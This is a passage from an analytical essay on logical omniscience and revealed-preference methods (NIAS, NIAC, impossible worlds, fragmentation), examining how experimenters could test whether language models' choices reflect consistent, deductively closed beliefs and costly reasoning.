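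The condition also depends on how the observer divides a prompt into sentences. It allows the agent to miss q if the observer counts "p" and "if p then q" as two sentences, but not if the observer counts them as one sentence joined by "and".

Language models also do not seem to be most reliable at inferences from a single sentence. In *Prove What You Can*, the automated prover rejected steps that restated a sentence far more often than steps from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The rejected steps were invalid inferences that the models made, not valid ones that they missed, so they do not refute simple implication, but they give no reason to expect it to hold.

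### Bets on descriptions

Lipman's acts are functions from consistent states to payoffs, which causes a problem in the example that motivates the theory. The box pays $200 in every consistent state, so it is formally the same act as $200 in plain view. The theory allows the agent to rank this act below $190 before the hint and above $190 afterwards, but not to refuse the box while accepting $200 in cash, given the same information. Yet an agent that cannot compute the digit should behave this way, and offering the cash is the natural check that its preferences are stable.

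As a remedy, Lipman suggests defining acts on sentences instead of states, and several later theories do something similar. In the framework of Blume and colleagues, the options are short programs such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google". The agent need not treat two descriptions of one event alike, so "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" can lead to different choices. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) also describes the effects of an action in sentences. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" does not specify the side effects, and the agent's preferences reveal how it fills them in.

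Describing the options this way does not determine a unique set of hidden states. In one example from Blume and colleagues, the agent ranks the four options it can build from one test and two basic actions. Even after settling on a set of states, the observer can infer from the ranking only that the agent gives the test a probability above one half.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, get further by offering bets on lists of sentences. A ticket pays a fixed amount if at least one sentence on its list is true. The agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a list that includes ψ never makes the ticket more valuable to them. In the "Linda" experiment, 85% of participants thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Such people should pay more for a ticket that wins on either sentence than for one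 that wins only on "bank teller". That would reveal a world in which the longer sentence is true and the shorter one is false.

If the agent's preferences over tickets are transitive, some set of worlds reflects the implications the agent perceives. There is a largest such set and, if the language is finite, a smallest one, and every set between them also fits. The largest and smallest sets are unique apart from duplicates and labels, so the observer can tell which worlds the choices require and which they only permit.

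Lipman's theory does not give a single smallest set of impossible worlds. The two explanations of the invented agent share no impossible world, and each stops working if any of its impossible worlds is removed. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin get a sharper result partly by requiring that two statements can be true together in a world only if the agent perceives some further statement, also true there, as implying both. This requirement restricts open contradictions before any data are collected.

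Their approach does not accommodate the one-step reasoner either. Suppose an agent sees that a implies b and that b implies c, but not that a implies c. Because b implies c, it should be indifferent between a ticket on {c} and one on {b, c}. Because a implies b, it should be indifferent between {b, c} and {a, b, c}. And because b implies c, it should be indifferent between {a, b, c} and {a, c}. If indifference is transitive, {a, c} is worth no more to the agent than {c}. The same argument holds if the same other sentences are added to each list, so the agent does perceive that a implies c. An agent that misses the connection must have intransitive preferences over these four tickets. In Lipman's theory, the failure appears only when preferences are compared across information sets, and the preferences after each one can be orderly.

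Some of the same mistakes can be explained without impossible worlds. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (Piermont, 2021) keeps ordinary states and lets the agent misread events. A ticket on event H is then worth the probability of what the agent takes H to mean. For example, a buyer may learn nothing from a seller's silence about quality, when a rational buyer would infer that the quality is poor. Choices identify the misreading, just as they identify perceived implications in the other theory. Whether an observer infers impossible worlds from choices therefore depends partly on which kind of representation the observer looks for.

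### How many choices can an observer collect?

Lipman worried that nobody could observe enough of an agent's conditional preferences to test the theory conclusively. The worry is serious with people, because an experimenter cannot make them forget a sentence they have heard, but the experimenter can start a new conversation with a language model for each information set.

Each new conversation has to start with no memory of earlier ones. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* notes that many personal assistants and coding agents work with context about their user as well as their task. Such an agent may carry information from one test to the next unless the experimenter clears the user context too.

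Resetting does nothing about the number of cases. Three sentences give eight information sets, ten give 1,024, and twenty give over a million. If the observer takes agreement with single sentences for granted, it is enough to compare each information set with the same set plus one sentence. This still means 12 comparisons for three sentences, 5,120 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty. Nor is one choice enough for each set. The experiment in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of life stories and asked which life it would prefer. To apply the theory to such choices, an experimenter would have to repeat the pairs after every information set. (Repeating them with different options on offer is also how Lipman proposes to infer the cost of computation.)

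The format of the questions has to stay the same throughout. The title of *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a reversal between two formats, and according to the post, reasonable individual answers don't establish that a model has one stable preference ordering. If an experimenter asked for choices in one prompt and prices in another, an inconsistency caused by the change of format could be mistaken for a failure to recognise an equivalence. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that economic experiments on language models still lacked established guidelines, and proposed eight practical tactics for designing such experiments.

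Refuting consistency takes much less data than confirming it. Five of the eight information sets are enough to show that the one-step agent is inconsistent: {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. A single reliable reversal shows that the agent treats {a} and {a, c} differently. It is harder to show that it treats {a} like {a, b}, and {b} like {b, c}, because these claims cover every possible pair of acts and the experimenter can offer only some of them. If an untried bet would have separated {a} from {a, b}, the apparent violation of transitivity would disappear. The experimenter therefore has to include the bets most likely to reveal a difference, such as one on Cleo, before concluding that the agent learned nothing from a sentence.

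## Can the cost of thinking be recovered from choices?

Economists don't need impossible worlds to model an agent that can't work out the 10,000th digit of √2. They can ask about many digits instead of one. Suppose an experimenter picks a position at random from the first million digits and asks whether the digit there is even. The state is the correct answer, "even" or "odd", and both are possible because some of the digits are even and others are odd. Computing for a while gives the agent a signal about the state, much as glancing at a screen full of dots gives a person one, and computing for longer gives a better signal.

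This population reading avoids the difficulty in Geanakoplos's example of mathematical proof, where "the theorem is false" was not a possible state. If someone draws a conjecture from a list of true and false ones, "true" and "false" are ordinary states. But the reading requires the unusual assumption that the agent doesn't know the wording of the question. The position logically determines the digit, so an agent that knew the position and everything that follows from it would always know the state. The agent is instead assumed to know only its signal, and it is still logically omniscient about that.

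The experimenter set the budget in the earlier model of budgeted knowledge, but here the agent decides how much to compute. A sensible decision depends on what a right answer is worth, so an observer can try to infer the cost of the agent's thinking from its accuracy at different stakes.

### Accuracy at two stakes

The observer needs state-dependent choice data. For each decision problem i, let Pᵢ(a, ω) be the share of trials in which the correct answer is ω and the agent chooses a. The observer does not see the agent's signal or computation.

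Suppose half the drawn digits are even. A right answer pays $1 in one problem and $10 in the other, and a wrong answer pays nothing. The agent is right 60% of the time at the low stake and 80% at the high one:

| | Even, $1 | Odd, $1 | Even, $10 | Odd, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent says "even" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Agent says "odd" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin found in 2015 what such data must look like if the agent makes the best use of whatever it has learned. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, restate their condition, which has the name No Improving Action Switches (NIAS). For every action a that the agent chooses and every alternative b,

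Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(b, ω)

where u is the agent's utility. In words, the agent could not do better by choosing b every time it now chooses a. The condition considers only wholesale switches because the observer can't see which signal the agent had in which trial. The data satisfy NIAS exactly when some private information would make the choices optimal for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule from the true frequencies.

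The table passes. When the agent says "even" at the low stake, it earns $0.30 per trial on average, and it would earn $0.20 by saying "odd" in the same trials. If a correct "odd" paid $2 instead of $1, the agent would earn $0.40 by switching, and the same answers would fail.

NIAS takes the agent's learning as given. Caplin and Mark Dean added a condition, also in 2015, for whether the agent chose sensibly what to learn. Let Vᵢ(j) be the most the agent could earn in problem i using the information that its choices reveal in problem j. No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) requires, for every sequence of problems 1, 2, …, n,

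V₁(1) + V₂(2) + … + Vₙ(n) ≥ V₁(2) + V₂(3) + … + Vₙ(1)

so the agent could not earn more in total by passing its attention round the problems. In the example, it earns 0.6 × $1 + 0.8 × $10 = $8.60 across the two problems. If it exchanged its levels of accuracy, it would earn 0.8 × $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $6.80, so the data pass. The costs of learning don't appear in the condition because the exchange leaves their total unchanged. Together, NIAS and NIAC hold exactly when some cost of learning explains the data.

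An agent with a fixed capacity has to meet a stricter standard. It can choose from a fixed menu of ways to learn, all of them free, so it should always use the one that earns most:

Vᵢ(i) ≥ Vᵢ(j) for every i and j

The example violates this condition. The agent reached 80% accuracy at the high stake, so 80% was also available at the low stake, where it would have earned $0.80 instead of $0.60. When only the size of the reward changes, as it does here, a fixed-capacity agent must be equally accurate at every stake, while an agent with costly learning can become more accurate as the stakes rise, but not less.

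The data also limit what the cost can be. The agent could have raised its accuracy from 60% to 80% when a right answer was worth $1 but chose not to, so the extra accuracy must cost it at least $0.20 per question. It did raise its accuracy when a right answer was worth $10, so the cost is at most $2. Testing rewards between $1 and $10 would narrow the range. If the agent's accuracy were still 60% at $4 but reached 80% at $5, the cost would be between $0.80 and $1.

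A specific theory of the cost makes sharper predictions. The most common one measures learning by Shannon's mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state. With two equally likely answers, the logarithm of the odds of being right should then grow in proportion to the stake. Accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, so multiplying the stake by ten should raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and accuracy to 98%. The agent's accuracy of 80% therefore refutes this theory of the cost, but not the general idea that learning is costly.

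### Counting balls and checking equations

Caplin, Martin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Dean and Nathaniel Neligh in which 52 people judged whether 49 or 51 of the 100 balls on a screen were red. A right answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose with that chance, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%. These results satisfy NIAS and NIAC but are inconsistent with the fixed-capacity model.

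In a second experiment by Dean and Neligh, which is closer to the problem of logical omniscience, 55 people saw seven equations and judged whether three or four of them were correct. Each equation's correctness is a matter of arithmetic and so is the same in every possible world, although the number of correct equations varies between displays. Accuracy was about 83% at the lowest reward and 84% at the highest, a difference too small to reject fixed capacity. As Caplin and colleagues point out, people who already do well for a small reward have little room to improve.

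In another experiment, 81 people counted dots and also judged the size of angles. Their accuracy at counting was about 24 percentage points higher in the highest quarter of rewards than in the lowest, while their accuracy at judging angles barely changed. Caplin and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity suits tasks where extra effort doesn't help. Language models might show a similar division, with fixed capacity describing their recall of facts and costly learning better describing their deductions. OpenAI's o4-mini gained almost nothing on factual questions from eight times as much reasoning, whereas reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent on equivalent questions.

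### An X-ray classifier that learned less than it could

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, ran the same tests on a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 1.3% of the 112,120 images were labelled as pneumonia. They varied the stakes by changing the loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimise. A weight β, set to 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, determined how heavily errors on pneumonia images counted relative to errors on other images. They trained the network about 400 times at each weight and averaged its predictions to remove noise.

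If the network believes that pneumonia has probability γ, the score that minimises its expected loss is

βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

At β = 0.99, an image with the average 1.3% chance of pneumonia should get a score of about 0.56. The network's scores followed this formula closely, which is evidence for NIAS. Anyone who read that score as a 56% probability of pneumonia would badly misjudge what the network had learned.

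The test rejected fixed capacity with a p-value of 0.001. Predictions from training at β = 0.7 did best under all three loss functions the researchers used to judge them. Under the β = 0.9 loss, for example, the average penalty was 0.03349 after training at 0.7 and 0.03352 after training at 0.9. The differences are tiny but systematic.

The data were consistent with costly learning, but only narrowly. If the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 exchanged what they had learned, the second network's gain would cancel more than 99% of the first one's loss, so a slightly larger gain would have violated NIAC. When the researchers resampled their data, only 53% of the samples satisfied NIAC exactly.

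Caplin and colleagues argue that their test is powerful because any other matching of the three sets of predictions to the three loss functions would have failed. But this is true of any data that pass without a tie, because passing means that the actual matching has the lowest total loss. With six possible matchings, a random one would have passed one time in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for costly learning, though it is good evidence against fixed capacity.

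The inferred costs may also be unrelated to electricity or computing time. Caplin and colleagues call them pseudo-costs because the training process only behaves as if some ways of learning were more costly. The stakes changed during training, and the finished network did not adjust its effort for each image. A language model that adjusts how long it reasons to the stakes in its prompt is more like the people counting balls.

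### When the observer does not know what the agent wants

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, applied NIAS and NIAC to language models. In one example, an agent built on Meta's LLaMA sorted texts into six levels of hate speech. From 200 pairs of a text's true level (the state) and the level the agent reported (the action), they estimated the agent's utility for each combination. The estimates were highest where the reported level was at or near the true one, and highest of all for recognising the most toxic texts. Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that language model agents act as Bayesian agents with bounded rationality.

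The sample is small, since 200 pairs spread over 36 combinations average fewer than six each. The main problem is that the same choices are used both to infer the agent's utility and to test whether the agent maximises it, and a larger sample would not fix that. The X-ray study avoided this because the researchers had written the loss function.

Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that arbitrary choices can satisfy both conditions if the observer knows neither the utility nor the cost. The simplest explanation of any data is then an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes and learns at no cost, because everything such an agent does is optimal. An observer who knows the utility can recover a set of possible costs, and one who knows the cost can recover a set of possible utilities.

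To rule out indifference as an explanation, Krishnamurthy requires each inequality to hold by at least a margin ε > 0. An indifferent agent neither gains nor loses from any switch, so it can't meet this requirement. Jain and Krishnamurthy go further and choose the utilities that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin.

The margin excludes little else. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time for $1 and only 60% for $10. It fails NIAC if it wants money, but it passes with room to spare if the observer may suppose that it cares ten times as much about the $1 questions. An agent that is wrong 80% of the time passes if the observer may suppose that it prefers wrong answers.

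In fact almost any data will pass. Let γₐ(ω) be the share of the trials with action a in which ω was the correct answer, and suppose that no two actions, in the same problem or in different ones, have exactly the same shares. In each problem, give the agent the utility

u(a, ω) = 2γₐ(ω) − Σ_ω′ γₐ(ω′)²

This is a quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward accurate probabilities. An agent whose beliefs match the shares for a does best by choosing a, so NIAS holds strictly. Suppose the cost of learning in each problem equals the average utility the agent gets there. The agent's net gain is then zero in every problem, and it would be negative with the information from any other problem, so NIAC also holds strictly. Multiplying all utilities and costs by the same number can then produce any margin the observer requires.

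So when an observer can choose both the costs and a separate utility for each problem, a pass is almost no evidence that a language model is rational. The utilities for the hate-speech agent still compactly describe which levels it confuses. To test rationality, the observer has to fix the utility beforehand. Dean and Neligh did this by paying in chances to win a single prize. An agent that maximises expected utility and prefers winning the prize to not winning it must value a 40% chance exactly eight times as much as a 5% chance. An experimenter could offer a language model the same rewards, but would first need evidence that the model has this preference.

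Only a language model's choices at different stakes, not its structure, can show whether it thinks harder when more is at stake. Jain and Krishnamurthy describe self-attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input, as a special type of rational inattention, the economists' name for choosing what to learn when learning is costly. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) also sets out a mathematical connection between the two. But a model can weigh its input in this way and still think no harder about a $10 question than about a $1 question.

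### Putting a price on reasoning tokens

An experimenter can often count the tokens a language model uses to reason, an advantage that people don't offer. Krishnamurthy shows how such a count could help, using an agent that collects observations one at a time and decides after each whether to stop and answer. The observer can treat everything the agent saw before stopping as one large signal, so NIAS and NIAC apply unchanged, with the total cost of continuing as the cost of learning. The observer doesn't need to know when the agent stopped. But in one of Krishnamurthy's examples, the observer knows the average number of observations in each problem and so can no longer choose the costs freely.

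The test is harder to pass if we know that tokens are costly to a language model. Suppose a model reasons for longer at one stake than at another, on questions from the same population, and ends up less accurate for both possible answers, though still better than chance. No utility function can justify the extra reasoning, because the model could have learned more with fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate when Gema and colleagues asked it to reason longer about counting problems. If higher stakes led to the same longer, less accurate reasoning without such a request, the result would refute costly learning.

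The limits on cost also give limits on the price of a token. Suppose the agent in the digit example used 100 tokens per question at the low stake and 600 at the high one. Its extra accuracy cost between $0.20 and $2, so it acted as if each of the 500 extra tokens cost between $0.0004 and $0.004. An experimenter could compare this range with what the tokens cost to produce. In the X-ray study, Caplin and colleagues similarly propose comparing inferred costs with the computing resources that a network uses in training.

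### What an average over questions hides

The same 80% accuracy can come from very different states of knowledge. One agent might be 80% confident about every digit. Another might know 60% of the digits for certain and guess the rest, and if half of those guesses are right, it also scores 80%. The method attributes to each agent the least informative signal that fits the data, so it describes both as 80% confident about every digit. Adding a third option, a sure $7 instead of answering a $10 question, would distinguish them. The first agent would always answer, because its answers are worth $8 on average. The second would take the $7 for the 40% of digits it doesn't know, because a guess is worth only $5 on average.

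The method also assumes that the agent knows how common each answer is in the population. Large numbers are rarely prime, so a language model might expect few primes even if the experimenter has made 90% of the numbers prime. It might then answer "not prime" so often that most of the numbers it rejects are prime. That would violate NIAS, even though the model's only mistake was about which numbers the experimenter chose.

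Most importantly for deductive closure, the data do not show how the sentences within a problem are related. Suppose a prompt contains p and "if p then q", and the agent has to say whether q is true. The theory treats a wrong answer as an ordinary error by an agent with a weak signal, just as it would if the prompt contained no premises. If adding a lemma to the prompt makes the agent more accurate, the observer can describe this as a lower cost of learning. But the theory does not predict which sentences will lower the cost or by how much, whereas a set of inference rules does. If two logically equivalent prompts lead to different choices, the partition model is refuted, but this theory can treat them as two problems with different costs.

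The observer can make some logical relations visible by joining questions. Suppose each trial asks the agent about both φ and "not φ", and pays $1 for each right answer. An agent that says "yes" to both always earns $1. If φ is true in a share x of those trials, the agent would earn 2x dollars on average by saying "yes" to φ and "no" to "not φ", and 2(1 − x) with the opposite answers. One of these amounts exceeds $1 unless x is exactly one half, so the agent almost certainly violates NIAS. But joining the questions also brings back part of the assumption that the population reading was meant to avoid. Every state is consistent, so the theory now implies that the agent recognises that φ and "not φ" can't both be true.

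### Lipman's route to the same cost

Lipman's theory tracks these logical relations, and he also proposed using it to infer the cost of computation. The observer would examine how the worlds derived from an agent's choices change with the options on offer. An agent with more at stake should think harder and recognise more equivalences, so the observer should need fewer impossible worlds to explain its choices.

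The box with the hidden digit shows how this could work. An agent that cares only about expected money, and thinks all ten digits equally likely, takes the sure $190 instead of the box. If it worked out the digit first, it would expect to take the box nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $190 = $199. Knowing the digit is worth $9 to the agent. If all the amounts were 100 times as large, knowing it would be worth $900.

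Suppose the agent takes the sure payment at the small stakes, but takes the box at the large ones whether or not it is told that the digit is not 1. The observer needs a world with an empty box to explain the first choice but not the second. Computing the digit must therefore cost the agent between $9 and $900. The same reasoning gave the limits on cost in the population example, but here it applies to a single mathematical fact and shows which equivalence the agent missed at the small stakes.

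Both methods face an old objection to models that treat an agent's limits as the result of an optimal choice. Deciding how long to think itself takes thought, and may be harder than the original problem. Lipman answers that the objection does not apply to a representation of preferences, because the representation describes only what the agent manages to do, not how. Caplin, Martin and Marx take the same view of the X-ray network, which need only behave as if it were weighing costs. This answer is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the recovered cost. A language model might reason for longer about questions where mistakes matter more because training rewarded this, without comparing costs and benefits when it answers.

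Lipman's method needs much more data than NIAS and NIAC, which require only the frequency of each answer at a few stakes. His theory requires a complete ranking of acts after every information set, and the observer would have to collect all of these rankings again for each set of options. The proposal also conflicts with the theory behind it. An observer learns a ranking by offering the agent a series of choices, but if the agent thinks harder about some choices than others, its answers may not form a single ranking. The observer would have to hold the agent's thinking fixed while collecting each ranking and let it vary only between sets of options.

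## Do a language model's answers come from a single state of knowledge?

To hold an agent's thinking fixed, an experimenter has to decide what counts as the agent. The models of knowledge discussed so far all assign an agent one state of knowledge for each information set. The agent is obvious when the subject is a person in a laboratory, but with a language model it could be the trained network, whose weights are the same in every conversation. It could also be a single run, in which the network produces one sampled response to a prompt, or a run at a particular point, after some reasoning but before the answer.

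These candidates can differ because of how a model produces text. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. If the answer is a single token, every run of a prompt is in the same state until that draw. If the model reasons first, each drawn token is added to the text the network reads next, so two runs of the same prompt can soon be reading different text.

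If we treat the network as the agent, it can appear to fail at deduction when no run did. Suppose that 90% of runs accept p, 90% accept q and 80% accept both, and that the runs that accept both are the ones that accept "p and q". If knowing a sentence means accepting it in at least 90% of runs, the network knows p and knows q but doesn't know "p and q", even though the knowledge in each run is closed under conjunction.

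### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single number can explain a model's answers to many prompts about the same case. The test covered 500 cases in each of three domains. Depending on the domain, the question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average outcome. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts required an estimate of how likely the event was, and the other 13 required a decision.

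Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, the second treated a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and the third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. An agent that cares only about expected gains and losses should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability, 20%, in all three.

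The researchers assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that the answer to yes-or-no prompt j depends on it through

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ > 0

The restriction matters because a single real number can encode any list of answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough. Here a higher z can only make "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated each prompt's α and β from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

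For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate when the researchers tested the formula on a domain and a way of framing the decision that they hadn't used to fit it. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the accuracy for any model. The weaker models' answers also depended on the framing. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one, although the researchers note that this could reflect risk aversion. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

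These results are evidence against the idea that highly capable models hold a different belief for each way of asking a question. They also suggest that the mismatch Pal and colleagues found between older models' stated probabilities and their bets is not a permanent feature of language models.

But each z concerns a single uncertain fact, so the results don't show whether beliefs about different sentences are consistent with each other. A model could assign stable probabilities of 0.95 to p, 0.95 to "if p then q", and 0.20 to q. It would pass this test on all three sentences, although given the first two probabilities, q should have a probability of at least 0.90.

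### How much depends on the reasoning so far

With each of the 16 prompts, the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, so they were comparing different runs of one network. In a further experiment, they compared answers that shared some of their reasoning. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five passages of reasoning without asking for a number, then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability. This gave 750 probabilities per domain for each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

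Typically, about half of the variation among answers to the same case came from which passage they continued. This share would be close to zero if the passage made no difference and close to one if it determined the answer. The other half may come partly from new reasoning, because the request for a probability included an instruction to reason again.

The share doesn't measure how far apart the beliefs were. If all the answers for a patient lay between 58% and 62%, the passages could account for half of the variation and still hardly matter. For a more informative measure, the researchers sampled 20 passages per case, followed each with all 16 prompts, and predicted some answers from others. Answers that followed the same passage were generally better predictors than answers that followed a different passage about the same case, and sometimes much better, but the latter usually had some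 predictive value too. Runs of one network therefore tend to share beliefs, but a run also acquires its own as it reasons.

### Stating a belief in one conversation and acting in another

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* examines models that state a probability in one conversation and choose an action in another. The tasks were four kinds of medical diagnosis, and the actions were to diagnose the condition, to rule it out, or to defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the action, the data should meet two conditions:

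- Once the observer knows the stated probability, the action carries no further information about the true diagnosis.
- As the stated probability rises, the choices shift towards actions that are better when the patient has the condition.

The researchers prove that data meet both conditions exactly when some approximately rational agent could hold the stated probabilities as its beliefs and act as the data show. The agent may choose partly at random, and the observer doesn't need to know its utility.

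The study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Using the model's action as well as its stated probability to predict the diagnosis reduced the error by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition and one clearly violated it.

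According to the researchers, a rational agent that fails the first condition must "know more than they say". This follows if one agent both speaks and acts, but if each run is a separate agent, the condition can fail even when every run is honest and rational. Suppose half the patients are ill, the medical record settles which ones, and each run independently reads the record correctly 70% of the time. A run that reads the record as showing illness honestly reports a 70% probability. That probability rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, if a second run diagnoses the illness, and falls to 50% if the second run rules it out. The second run's diagnosis adds information because it comes from a separate reading of the record.

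Averaging the reports of many runs would remove this effect. The average would be 58% for every ill patient and 42% for every healthy one, so a single action could add no information to it. The network would then pass a test that a pair of its runs fails.

### Choices made in a single token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. To avoid differences in reasoning, they had the models answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and no reasoning. For the seven open models, they read the network's scores for the two tokens instead of sampling answers. Their unit of observation is a model paired with one prompt.

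Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one, and preferences across three portfolios rarely formed a cycle. But when the same portfolio was labelled both A and B, ten of the twelve models favoured one label by at least six to one. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed the odds of choosing one original over the other.

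Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to obtain stable rankings. The averaged ranking describes the two prompts together, and either prompt alone might produce a different one. Averaging is sensible for estimating attitudes to risk. In a test of equivalent prompts, an experimenter would have to average over the same orders for both, because otherwise a preference for a label could look like a missed deduction.

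Buchanan and Foster compare these choices to "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, associative thinking. The choices show what a model prefers when it does almost no reasoning, which may differ from what it would prefer after deliberating.

Even at one moment in one run, more than one thing may count as what the model believes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical tools to read hidden facts about a game from a network's internal activity just before it chose a move. In four of five tasks, these readings were more accurate than the models' answers when asked. In about 95% of repeated two-player games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the opponent's strategy as read from the network.

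This doesn't establish that the network held a second, better belief. The opponent's strategy was close to how often the opponent had played each move, and a tool of the same kind that saw only the game history estimated that strategy almost as well. The models clearly failed to use information in their prompts, but the statistical tool may have done much of the processing that turned that information into a belief.

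### A closed state for each way of asking

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, following David Lewis, proposed that one person can have several belief states at once, each guiding behaviour in different situations. On this view, called fragmentation, each state is consistent and deductively closed, so any inconsistency in the person's beliefs is between states.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, who can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when he hears her name, but can't name her when asked who lives in 23-H. To describe Jack, we have to say both what he knows and which questions give him access to it. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns this idea into a decision theory. An agent has a table that pairs each type of choice situation with an ordinary, coherent probability function. The agent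 maximises expected utility using the function paired with its current situation.

An example from Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, shows how closure can fail. Let an agent know that it is raining, and know that rain means the football match is cancelled, but keep these facts in separate fragments:

| Asked about | Situations the agent can't rule out | It is raining | If it rains, the match is cancelled | The match is cancelled |
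|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | rain and cancelled; rain and played | known | not known | not known |
| The league's rules | rain and cancelled; dry and cancelled; dry and played | not known | known | not known |
| Both together | rain and cancelled | known | known | known |

Every situation in the table is logically possible, and the knowledge in each row is deductively closed. An observer who pools the answers from the top two rows will find an agent that knows both premises but not the conclusion. The bottom row shows the same agent after it combines the two fragments, leaving only the situation they share.

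This fits the results of Filbry and colleagues, whose models broke the rules of probability far more often in separate conversations than in a single one. It also avoids an awkward question for impossible-worlds models. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what impossible situation a chess player has in mind after overlooking an easy checkmate. It might be one where the opponent's bishop can't move or where the threat doesn't matter, but Schwarz finds no answer plausible because the player has the relevant knowledge and fails to access it.

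### When all the premises are in one fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that dividing knowledge into fragments leaves the same problem inside each fragment. If one fragment contains all the premises of a proof and all the rules it needs, that fragment contains the conclusion too, however long the proof is. Each of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-writing prompts contains all the premises, so a separate fragment for each prompt can't explain why GPT-5.2 failed to find some of the proofs. Mathematical facts such as the 10,000th digit of √2 cause a similar difficulty, because every fragment contains only possible worlds and the digit is the same in all of them.

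Stalnaker answers that someone who seems to doubt a theorem really doubts whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. Possible worlds where people use the words differently can represent this doubt, so we don't need impossible worlds. Jago had objected to a similar idea of Cresswell's by arguing that any logic student knows how "and" works. Elga and Rayo require only that an agent know how "and" works in the sentences the agent is attending to.

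In their example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a long, complicated sentence is true. The sentence contradicts itself, but at first Watson attends only to the whole and thinks it might be true. He then breaks it into pieces. As he attends to each piece, he learns how "and", "or" and "not" work there and adds that information to every row of his table. Eventually he sees the contradiction and declines the bet.

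Bjerring and Tang's argument still applies to an agent that knows a rule for all sentences, since a fragment containing the general rule and the premises also contains everything that follows from them by that rule. To avoid omniscience, an agent has to know the rule case by case. Some language models may lack even this case-by-case knowledge. When GPT-5.2 drew its invalid conclusion from "A16 or A15", the disjunction was already in the proof, so an inability to bring the premise and the conclusion together doesn't naturally explain the mistake. An observer can assign the mistake and the model's separate rejection of it to different fragments, but then the fragment used for the proof lacks basic information about "or" in a sentence the model was using.

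### What stops fragments from multiplying

An observer who posits a separate fragment for every prompt can fit almost any set of answers that are coherent within each prompt. This is another version of the lookup table. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this danger. They say the situations in the table should be specific enough to capture what the agent does but general enough to describe it systematically. They don't give a formula for balancing the two.

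An experimenter can make the requirement stricter by stating the division in advance, for example between prompts that ask for a bet and prompts that ask for a probability. An extra fragment is then justified only if it improves predictions of answers that the experimenter didn't use to fit the model. Adding a second hidden number, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* does, is close to such a test. The second number should have helped if bets and stated probabilities drew on substantially different beliefs, but it didn't.

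Assuming that each fragment is coherent also leads to predictions. Suppose an agent gives a card a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. Under Elga and Rayo's simplest rule, it must give "ace or heart" a probability of 16/52. An agent that gave a different answer while attending to all these sentences would violate the rule, although Elga and Rayo concede that it is often too demanding for people.

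### Which unit should an experimenter fix?

An experimenter comparing two logically equivalent prompts should define the unit of analysis as a particular version of the network together with the exact prompt, the sampling settings and the budget. The experimenter should then measure how often the model makes each choice over many fresh runs. A single run can't serve as the unit, because the first prompt and its answer would still be in the context when the model answered the second.

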